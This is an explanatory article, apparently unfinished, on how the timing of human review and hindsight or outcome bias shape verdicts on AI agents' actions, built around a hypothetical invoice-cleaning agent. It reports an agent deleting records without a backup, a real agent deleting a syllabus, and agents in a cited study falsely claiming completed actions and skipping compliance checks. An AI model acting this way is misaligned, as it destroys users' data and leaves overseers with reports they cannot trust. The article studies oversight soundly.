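# How the timing of human review shapes the verdicts overseers give on AI agents' actions

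## What a reviewer knows at each moment of an agent's run

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan through actions such as running code, sending e-mail or editing records. Human oversight means supervising those actions to catch and deal with the wrong ones. Much of this oversight is review, in which a person looks at what the agent did, or is about to do, and gives a verdict, such as an approval, a score or a finding of fault. The review can happen before an action, during the work, when the work is finished, or months later when the consequences are known. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people judge the past differently once they know how it turned out, so the timing of a review can change the verdict even when the action is the same.

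Agents raise the problem more sharply than chatbots because the user hands over some judgement along with the labour. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describe this as delegating discretion: the agent decides which procedure to follow, and what it ends up doing can drift away from what the user wanted. The full sequence of actions, together with what the agent observed after each one, is a run. (Papers often call it a trajectory.)

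### An agent clears duplicate invoices

Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts office asks an agent to remove duplicate invoices from the ledger before the month closes. The run has 12 steps. In steps 1 to 3 the agent opens the ledger and reads the invoices. In steps 4 to 6 it looks for pairs with the same supplier, date and amount, and marks one of each pair as surplus. At step 7 it deletes the marked records without making a backup. In steps 8 to 11 it recalculates what the company owes each supplier and updates the payment list, and at step 12 it writes the clerk a short summary.

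Whether step 7 does any harm depends on whether the ledger contains genuine invoices that look exactly like duplicates, which nobody has checked. A supplier who makes two deliveries on one day at the same price would send such a pair. The agent does the same thing for the same reasons whether or not the ledger contains any of these pairs, but if it does, step 7 destroys the company's record of money it owes. Otherwise, the books close cleanly.

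Real cases look much like this. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that an agent had deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude of the University of Chicago. Luckily, Dropbox still had the files.

### Five moments of review

**Before step 7**, the reviewer knows what the agent has done so far and what it proposes to do next. If she looks, she can see that the plan contains no backup. She does not know how the deletion will turn out, but she can still prevent all of the harm by refusing it or asking for a backup first. This is foresight review, in which she judges the action before its consequences are visible. It needs a checkpoint, where the agent stops and shows its work before going on.

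In theory this is the best of the five moments, but in practice people stop looking. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless, and Anthropic cited it while arguing for a mode that asks less often. Still, a user who has already approved many requests is not well placed to notice when one is different.

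**Just after step 7**, the reviewer knows that the records are gone and how many there were, but not whether any of them were genuine. She can no longer prevent the deletion, but she can stop the agent before step 8 builds new balances on a damaged ledger, and she can look for another copy while one is still likely to exist. Her memory is fresh, and the agent's reasons are a few lines up in the log. Passi and Singh argue for monitoring during the run because small early errors compound as the agent keeps working. They also think such monitoring is exceptionally hard, since the person has to interpret the record while the agent is rapidly adding to it.

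**At the end of the run**, the reviewer has the summary, the new balances and the whole log. The company has not yet paid anyone, so she can still hold back the payment list. But she has mostly lost track of the details. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a log of 7,230 words. Few people will read that much for every task, so most check the result instead, and a result can look fine when the work behind it was flawed. In the biology laboratory, an agent that should have averaged the movements of a group of fruit flies used a single fly's movements instead, and the figure fell within tolerance by chance. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and he found out only because the team went back through the steps.

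The summary may also be false. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) tested agents in finance, healthcare and code generation. Some claimed to have recorded or updated something without calling the tool that would do it, and others silently skipped required compliance checks. The clerk's agent could falsely report at step 12 that it had made a backup, and she would have to look in the log to find out. That check is mechanical, since she only has to see whether the log contains the tool call.

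**After the month-end accounts**, the reviewer knows how things turned out, at least so far. Either the books balance, or a supplier has sent a statement listing an invoice that the company cannot find. She can correct the accounts, pay the supplier and stop the agent from doing the same next month. But unless she wrote down what she thought of step 7 at the time, she has to reconstruct that judgment already knowing the outcome. This is hindsight review, in which she judges the action after some or all of its consequences are visible. The boundary is a bit blurry, because a reviewer looking just after step 7 already sees one consequence, the missing records, though not the one that matters.

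**A year later**, an auditor may or may not have asked for one of the deleted invoices. The reviewer knows more about the consequences than anyone did before, but probably less about the decision, since the office may have purged the log, the vendor may have replaced the model, and the clerk, who might have remembered how rushed that evening was, may have left. The reviewer can only prevent a repeat. A review this late easily turns into a search for someone to blame, and whoever clicked "approve" is the obvious candidate. Passi and Singh use an existing term, "moral crumple zones", for people who absorb the blame for failures that others did more to shape.

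### Two ways an outcome can distort a verdict

A reviewer could judge decision quality, meaning how good an action was given what the agent could have known when it took it. The decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. At step 7 the stakes were records that the company might never get back, and the odds were the chance that a marked invoice was genuine. A backup would have taken almost no effort. By that standard the deletion was a poor decision, and just as poor in the month when the books balanced.

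A reviewer who knows how a run ended may be subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60% chance of becoming president, but after the election remembers the figure as 80% or more. Roese and Vohs separate three levels of the bias. A person may misremember her own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believe the event was inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe she could have foreseen it herself ("I knew it would happen").

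Outcome bias is the tendency to give a decision's outcome more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, distinguished it from hindsight bias. They gave people the relevant probabilities and found that ratings of other people's decisions still depended on the result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated their first experiment with 692 participants.

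Suppose that before step 7 a careful reviewer would have put the chance of losing a genuine invoice at 5%. If she believes after the supplier complains that the chance was always more like 30%, her changed estimate shows hindsight bias. Now suppose that a colleague has the 5% figure in writing and accepts it, but still marks the deletion more harshly than he would have if the month had passed without a problem. He shows outcome bias. The two biases can add up when the complaint raises a reviewer's estimate of the risk and also counts against the agent separately. A written forecast should help with hindsight bias, but it can't fully cure outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's participants showed that bias even with the probabilities in front of them.

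None of this means that people should ignore what they learn from consequences. Roese and Vohs draw the line by what the knowledge is for. Once the office discovers that some suppliers deliver twice a day, it would be silly not to use that next month. The error is to treat the agent as though it had known this at step 7. (Whether it should have checked is a fair question, but the answer depends on what checking would have involved at the time.)

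### When an outcome is fair evidence

A bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, because bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives how much weight that evidence should get.

Suppose that half of an agent's decisions are sound. Sound decisions succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%. The reviewer has not read the log and knows only the result. Out of 100 decisions, she should expect this:

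| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Unsound | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

If the result was a failure, the probability that the decision was sound is

P(sound | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

If it was a success, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. So a failure should lower her estimate that the decision was sound from 0.5 to 0.2, while a success should raise it only to 0.6. Failures carry more information here because they are rarer and unsound decisions produce four times as many of them. A reviewer who thinks worse of the agent after a failure is, so far, reasoning correctly.

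How much the reviewer should update depends on what she already knew. If she had read the log and was 99% sure that the decision was sound, the same failure should lower her confidence only to about 96%. If she already knows everything that bears on soundness, her probability is already 0 or 1 and the outcome should not change it, so any change in her verdict is outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey make the same point by comparing what the judge and the decision maker know. An outcome can be fair evidence about facts that the decision maker had and the judge lacks. When the judge has all of those facts, the outcome adds no evidence, which is why their experiments told participants everything relevant. They also consider it fair to use outcomes to estimate probabilities. Someone who draws cards from an unfamiliar deck learns about the proportion of red cards, and an office that watches several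 deletions go wrong learns how often the matching rule fails. The office should use that knowledge to judge the next deletion, but not to revise its verdict on the last one.

Researchers have disagreed about how often judging decisions by their results is a bias. Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that other studies of the practice had not shown it to be one. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that their criticism rested on faulty logic and that researchers can study the practice without settling whether it is an error.

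A reviewer rarely knows everything about an agent's run, because logs have gaps, and an outcome can lead her to facts that the logs left out. Suppose the supplier's complaint prompts her to look further. The complaint is a good reason to look, but her verdict on step 7 should depend on what she finds. Back in the ledger, she might find a note, "two deliveries daily, do not merge", on a page that the agent opened at step 2. The log listed the page but not its contents. Her verdict should then get harsher, because the agent had the warning in front of it. She might instead find that the office's database is copied automatically every night and that the agent had confirmed this before deleting anything, in which case her verdict should soften. If she learns that the supplier began double deliveries that morning and had told no one, her verdict should stay the same.

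### What happens to a verdict afterwards

People use verdicts to train, correct or restrict agents, and a verdict used in this way is an oversight signal. A shifted verdict therefore matters more than it would if it were only kept on file.

In training, the basic method is to turn human judgements into a reward. Raters look at pairs of answers or runs and say which is better. Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each run a number r, chosen so that the numbers predict the raters' choices. A common formula is

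P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The agent then produces many new runs, the reward model scores them, and training makes the agent's high-scoring behaviour more likely. No human sees most of those runs, so the reward model applies the raters' habits to them unchecked. If the raters gave their verdicts at the end of the run, looking at a tidy ledger and a polite summary, the agent can learn that making backups brings no reward.

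Waiting for the consequences helps with that, and one training method, RLHS, collects feedback after simulating them. But waiting also lets luck affect the verdict. In the table above, a rater who approves every success and faults every failure will approve 30 unsound decisions and fault 5 sound ones, so 35 verdicts in 100 are wrong about the decision. Over thousands of runs, some of this error cancels out, because sound decisions still succeed more often and so receive more reward on average.

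Permissions usually rest on far fewer cases. Each approval that leads to no visible trouble makes the next one easier, and eventually the user stops asking to be consulted. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives Anthropic's figures: users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they are still paying attention but have moved their review from before the action to during or after it. For the invoice agent, three months without visible trouble might be enough for the user to let it delete without asking, even if it skipped the backup every time.

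Verdicts can also become rules. Bousetouane proposes that experts write their judgement into audit rules in advance, and that software then apply those rules to every test run. "Make a backup before deleting" would be easy to check, and the office could have written it in a good month or a bad one. But after a bad month, it might instead ban the agent from the ledger and go back to having a tired clerk delete the duplicates by hand.

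## The same decision judged after a good and a bad outcome

To measure how much an outcome sways a verdict, researchers give different readers the same description of a situation with different endings, then compare their answers. Most of these experiments are decades older than AI agents, and they concern people judging other people or historical events.

### Knowing the ending

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports experiments in which students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were fighting in their own mountains, and the British commanders were used to war on the plains. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in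 psychotherapy.

Each event came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read the passage alone. Four other groups read the same passage plus one sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact. (Only one of the four had really happened, so three of these groups read a false ending.) Everyone then gave a probability for each outcome. These are the averages for the Gurkha war, with 20 English-speaking students in each group:

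| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The right-hand column adds up to about 171% because each group thought the ending it had read had been fairly likely all along. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the four events, and the probability rose in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The British victory, shown in the table, had the largest increase.

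The ending also changed which facts looked important. Students rated the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking class, the average rating for the remark that British officers had learned caution only after defeats was 4.28 among students given no ending, 5.78 among those who had read that the British won and 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. Similarly, a reviewer who opens an agent's log after a complaint may well find that the missing backup at step 7 of the invoice run stands out, though it was one detail among many the evening before.

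These shifts aren't obviously a mistake, because an ending can be informative. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and Fischhoff granted that nobody can say what the correct probability was for an event that happened only once. His next two experiments addressed this possibility. In one, 80 students read an ending and then tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. This should have removed the effect of anything they had learned from the ending, but the average shift was still 9.2 points. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had not known the ending. Their guesses were off in the same direction, by 8.7 points. Neither figure differed significantly from the original 10.8.

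For the British victory, the shift almost vanished when students tried to ignore the ending (29.4% without knowing it, 29.8% knowing it), which Fischhoff attributed to sampling error. But the general pattern suggests that telling a reviewer to disregard the result does not reliably produce a fair verdict.

People also misremember forecasts they actually made. Fischhoff describes a study he did with Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, participants estimated how likely various events were to happen on the trips. Two weeks to six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

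### How large hindsight bias is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in their meta-analysis *The hindsight bias*, pooled the results of 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement, which they called small. They calculated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

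*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. (Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.) At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. The other analysis's correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of roughly 0.35, so the two results are close. Both analyses also found larger effects for almanac-style quiz questions, so the effect is probably somewhat smaller for a reviewer reading a real case.

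Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, in the version where people answer as if they did not know the outcome, and found a d of 0.60. Attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment has low replicability. Two failures don't outweigh 95 studies, but pooled estimates tend to be too high when failed studies stay unpublished, and only 12 of those 95 were unpublished.

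### The physician's decision to operate

Fischhoff's students estimated how likely events were, but a reviewer of an agent has to judge whether it decided well. Baron and Hershey tested how people judge decisions directly. In their best-known case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

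Participants rated the decision from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). The instructions reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. Baron and Hershey picked the 8% figure after pilot tests to make the decision look difficult, which means the outcome could easily sway the ratings.

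In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania each judged 15 medical decisions, with matching versions of a case placed far apart in the list. The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all seven matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. But students gave both versions the same rating 46% of the time, often because they remembered and repeated their earlier answer. In one pair, about a doctor who ordered a worthless test, the outcome made practically no difference.

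Knowing the outcome can affect such a rating in two ways. With hindsight bias, learning of the death makes the reader think it was likely, so the physician looks reckless. With outcome bias, the reader judges the decision more harshly because of the death, even while still putting the risk at 8%. Baron and Hershey stated the risk to prevent hindsight bias and isolate outcome bias.

Attention may explain why people mark the physician down even though they accept the 8% figure, since a death on the operating table makes the arguments against operating harder to put aside. In a second experiment, 41 participants also rated how important each argument was. When the physician had decided to operate, participants gave the arguments for operating more weight after a success. When the patient had decided, the same analysis found no such difference, even though the outcome still affected ratings of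 the decision. Baron and Hershey could not account for the discrepancy and concluded that attention is at most a partial explanation.

### What participants said about using outcomes

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in the first experiment whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight also said they had not taken the outcome into account, yet all four had rated successes higher, by averages ranging from 0.29 to 1.43 points.

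A fourth experiment asked 29 people the same question in writing and had them predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. After Baron and Hershey excluded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes should count, a small bias remained in both measures. The people who defended using outcomes gave some odd reasons. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

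### A larger replication

Twenty students is a very small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated the heart case online with 692 participants, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Each participant saw one of four versions, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before rating anything, participants had to correctly answer questions about the case, including one about the percentage of patients who die from the operation.

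| Who decided | Study | Success | Failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the replication, the effect size (d) was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which is large by the standards of psychology. Given the entry questions, people overlooking the 8% probably doesn't explain the gap.

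These participants also disagreed with the Pennsylvania students about whether one should take the outcome into account. Most thought one should, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). They answered just after rating a case whose outcome they knew, however, so some may have been justifying their own ratings. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96 (d = 0.64), though with so few people the confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

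The researchers also tested possible explanations for the outcome bias. They expected participants to hold the decision-maker more responsible after a failure, but responsibility ratings averaged 6.01 out of 7 after success and 5.51 after failure. After reading that the operation had succeeded, participants were also more inclined to think that most people would choose it (4.04 out of 5, against 3.78 after failure). In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias, while responsibility ratings accounted for none of it.

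Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it is impossible to tell whether success raised the ratings, death lowered them, or both.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, includes the same case. They rated the decision at 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, and a later wave of the survey gave similar figures. The stated risk of death also changed, from 8% to 2%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome. If the wordings pair up in the order listed, the people who read about the death also read the lower risk, which should have led them to judge the physician less harshly.

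### Judging one version or both

The students in the 1988 study saw both outcomes, whereas a reviewer at work normally sees only one. People who notice that two cases match may try to judge them consistently. In *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) warns that judging both versions shrinks the effect, and describes an earlier study that avoided this problem by having people judge ten decisions, then judge them again a week later with different outcomes.

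Judging both versions may only slightly shrink the gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes. Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018), in *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, gave the heart case to students in Barcelona, who rated the decision from 1 to 7. Of these students, 176 judged both versions and 684 judged one. Those who worked in Spanish, their native language, rated the decision higher after a good outcome, by 0.37 points if they saw both versions and 0.42 if they saw one. For those who worked in English, the differences were 0.48 and 0.54. In both languages, the gap was just over a tenth smaller among students who saw both versions.

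The differences between populations are much bigger. The gap for the physician was 1.36 in the online replication and about a third of that among the Barcelona students, on scales of the same length. No single one of these figures is a reliable guide to the gap in a new group of reviewers.

Vives and colleagues also had 159 people judge their own decision, which Baron and Hershey had not tried. Participants chose between two imaginary brokers, one with a 43% chance of success and the other with 54%. Twenty minutes later they learned that they had made or lost €750. Those working in Spanish rated their choice 6.28 out of 7 after a gain and 4.93 after a loss, and those working in English rated it 6.36 and 3.92. By then many remembered the odds poorly, so a loss could have lowered their ratings both directly and by making the odds seem worse than they were. A bad outcome could affect a clerk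 in the same two ways if the clerk approved a deletion and must later say whether that was wise.

### Is it rational to use the outcome?

By Bayes' rule, a bad result counts against a decision only if bad results are more common after unsound decisions than after sound ones. In the heart case, participants had read that 8% of patients die. That risk comes from the operation, and it is the same whether or not choosing the operation was wise. If p is the reader's probability that the decision was sound before she learns the ending, then

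P(sound | death) = (p × 0.08) / (p × 0.08 + (1 − p) × 0.08) = p.

The death tells her nothing, and her rating should not move.

This assumes that she believes what she has read. Real physicians examine their patients, so she might suspect that this one knew more than the description says. Suppose she thinks that half of such decisions are sound, and that the risk of death is 6% when the decision is sound and 10% when it isn't. The overall risk is still 8%, but a death lowers her probability that the decision was sound from 50% to 37.5%, while a success raises it to about 51%. If she would rate a sound decision 3 and an unsound one −3, her average rating would be about 0.8 points higher after a success than after a death. With ratings of 2 and −1, the gap would be about 0.4. A modest suspicion could therefore produce much of what Baron and Hershey found for the physician, without any bias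 in how she uses the outcome. Baron and Hershey admit that participants may not have believed what they read, but they count doubt without good reason as a bias too.

Some of their results fit this account. The outcome mattered less when the patient made the decision, and a patient is less likely than a physician to have private medical knowledge. In the fourth experiment, participants read that the physician had no further relevant information and did not perform the operation. On a scale from −30 to 30, the gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 3.0 points for the heart case, compared with 4.2 in the second experiment, and 2.3 for a similar liver case, compared with 5.7. The two experiments had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that part of the effect in the medical cases was reasonable inference.

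The third experiment instead used a gamble. A man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. He knows no more about the wheel than the reader does. On the same 60-point scale, 40 participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, their ratings still depended on what the gamble would have paid. They rated his choice at 15.1 if he would have won nothing and 9.3 if he would have won the $300.

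The fifth experiment tested whether people judge a decision by the evidence behind it or by its outcome. Members of a class on decision making imagined a fellow student choosing a deck of cards for both of them, where a red card would win each of them $20. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix. In two of the four conditions, the student drew from the mystery deck first, put the card back, and switched to the ordinary deck. If every mix was equally likely to begin with, drawing a red card raises the chance that the next card from the mystery deck will be red to about two thirds, so switching is a mistake. Drawing a black card lowers that chance to about a third, so switching is right.

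The student who lost had therefore decided better than the student who won. Before and after learning the results, participants said how willing they would be to let this student choose for them again. Of the 29 who read about two wins, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The objection is partly right, and it is strongest when the record is incomplete, as an agent's log usually is. When a clerk marks an agent down after a complaint, her verdict may reflect both a fair guess about what the log left out and a reaction to the bad news. Nobody could tell from the verdict alone how much each contributed.

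### When the decision-maker is an AI system

No published experiment seems to have done for an AI system what Baron and Hershey did for the physician, which was to state the odds, keep the decision fixed, vary only the result and ask how good the decision was. The closest is *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021), in which 513 online participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Many people fell seriously ill if the season was dry, but nobody did if it was rainy.

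Participants rated how wrong the action was, from 1 to 7. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no overall difference to the ratings. What Jarvis knew accounted for roughly 19% of the variation in the ratings (after setting aside the other factors), while the outcome accounted for about 2%. The effect of the outcome depended on which of these Jarvis was, though Stuart and Kneer advise against making much of such a small difference.

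This is a test of moral judgement, so it is weaker evidence of how people judge decision quality. Baron and Hershey pointed out that people can reasonably assign more blame for worse results, because severe harm suggests negligence and punishing it sets a clear precedent. Participants also did not know how likely a dry season was, so the outcome could have changed their estimate of the risk.

The wrongness ratings also fit poorly with the popular generalisation, reported in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, what Jarvis knew should have mattered less for the robot than for the human, but it had similar effects on the ratings of all three. The comparison is loose, since knowing about a side effect is not the same as intending it. Still, the generalisation comes from a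 model fitted across many different scenarios, which is weaker evidence about the effect of outcomes than changing the weather within a single scenario.

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) had 1,157 participants rate an AI manager that either did or did not select them as best player. Being selected had the largest effect on all six ratings, including fairness and competence, while cues about the AI's competence had only small effects. This isn't clear evidence of an outcome effect, because the outcome was the AI's own decision. Participants who were passed over may have thought the AI chose wrongly, and the study can't separate that from resentment.

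The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could add a note to the invoice agent's log giving a 5% risk of losing a genuine record, then show the log to two groups. They would tell one group that a supplier later complained and the other that the books balanced, and ask both to rate step 7. Comparing these ratings with those of a third group, told no outcome, would show which outcome had changed the verdict.

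## Clinicians, jurors and mission managers reviewing past decisions

Most participants in the laboratory studies of outcome bias were students or online volunteers, who had no special knowledge of the decisions and no duty to judge them fairly. Professional reviewers often know the work well, and jurors in a negligence case have a legal duty to set hindsight aside. The evidence mostly suggests that such knowledge and duties offer little protection against outcome bias, though all of it is about people judging other people.

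### Doctors reviewing other doctors' cases

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and gave each set to different reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study. Each reviewer rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

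The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent and rose by 28 when a permanent injury became temporary. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers gave significantly harsher ratings when the injury was more severe. The ratings differed this much even though every patient in the study was injured and none had a good outcome.

Reviewers may have inferred from a permanent injury that the summary left out a lapse, but anyone who thought the summary gave too little detail could have answered "impossible to judge".

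Like the heart-case experiments, this study had no group that reviewed the care without learning the outcome. Gupta and colleagues (2011) included such a group in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, in which 587 emergency physicians rated six cases ranging from poor to outstanding care. Good outcomes raised the ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them. For middling care, the outcome shifted ratings by about one step on a five-step scale, for example from "good" to "average". The effect was smaller when the care was clearly good or clearly bad. The bias did not seem concentrated in particular doctors, which suggests that a hospital couldn't remove it by replacing a few reviewers.

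Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, adapted four of these cases for 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. These are the shares who rated the care as adequate in three of them:

| Case, and the quality of care it was meant to show | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
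| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the change came from the bad outcome, while in the chest pain case most of it came from the good one. This is partly because the abdominal pain share, at 84%, had little room to rise, and the chest pain share, at 8%, had little room to fall. Still, it means that a reviewer who knows the outcome is most likely to condemn decent work that ended badly and to excuse poor work that ended well. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference.

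The Dutch doctors also estimated how likely a bad outcome had been. For the abdominal pain case, the average estimate was 15% among those who read no outcome and 32% among those who read a bad one. Nobody had told them the risk, so hindsight bias probably also contributed to the harsher ratings. Years of experience made no difference, though two thirds had at least ten years.

Hospitals also review deaths by going back through the patient's notes. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, on the medical blog St Emlyn's, describes a 2019 survey by Banham-Hall and Stevens that tested whether knowing the outcome changes how British clinicians judge care. The clinicians scored the care in three sets of notes from 1 to 5, as if preparing for a hospital quality meeting. When doctors had sent home a patient with a swollen leg, participants scored the care as good if they read that the patient had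 recovered and poor if they read that the patient had died the next day. Scores for a headache case also fell from adequate to poor when the outcome was worse, but a chest pain case showed no such bias. Senior clinicians were as susceptible as junior ones.

Clinicians in Britain have a legal duty to be open with families about mistakes. Banham-Hall and Stevens worried that a biased reviewer could therefore lead a hospital to tell a family that an error killed their relative when it didn't.

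### The same flood risk before and after the flood

In a negligence case, a court has to judge a precaution by what the defendant could have known before the accident. US courts often use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. If B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause, then the defendant should have taken the precaution when

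B < P × L.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can apply Hand's formula after an accident. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if ice or debris began to dam the river. A flood would cost $1,000,000. Under the formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

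One group of students acted as a planning committee before the bridge's first winter. The others acted as jurors in a trial and learned that the city had decided against an operator, that a barge and ice had then lodged under the bridge, and that the resulting flood had damaged a bakery, which was suing the city. Both groups heard nearly identical testimony from the same six witnesses.

This testimony left room for disagreement. The river had risen to dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, and a retired dock inspector thought that boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years. If the two were unrelated, both would happen in about one year in a hundred. But high water probably helps to loosen boats, and ice could block the bridge without a loose boat, so the true risk might be a good deal higher. Even so, an estimate below 10% was not reckless.

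Of the 25 committee members, 6 (24%) chose to hire the operator and 19 (76%) chose not to. Of the 51 jurors, 29 (57%) held the city liable for negligence because it had not hired one.

All of the jurors were told to use only the information available when the city made its decision. About half were also warned by the judge that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked to think of all the ways in which events might have gone differently. The extra warning showed no sign of a benefit, as 56.0% of the jurors who heard it held the city liable, compared with 57.7% of those who didn't. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of 20 percentage points.

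Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the jurors hadn't imagined other outcomes. In earlier studies that had reduced hindsight bias, participants had to give reasons why things might have turned out differently, or list facts that supported other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested a verdict form that would make jurors write down alternatives, and also mentioned splitting the trial into stages.

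The result has other possible explanations. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, is partly about blame. The jurors also heard nothing about the burden of proof, which would normally favour the city. And the students may have decided first, then picked a probability above or below 10% to match. Those who wanted the operator gave an average of about 16% on the committee and 18% on the jury, while those who didn't gave about 7% in both settings.

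Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the committee could have been the biased group, because people may underestimate a disaster that has never happened. That would also be a problem when people review an AI agent's actions in advance, since a user who approves a deletion has usually not yet seen one go wrong. Bias in the committee wouldn't justify the jurors' judgments, however, because the legal standard is what seemed reasonable at the time.

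### Legal rules against hindsight

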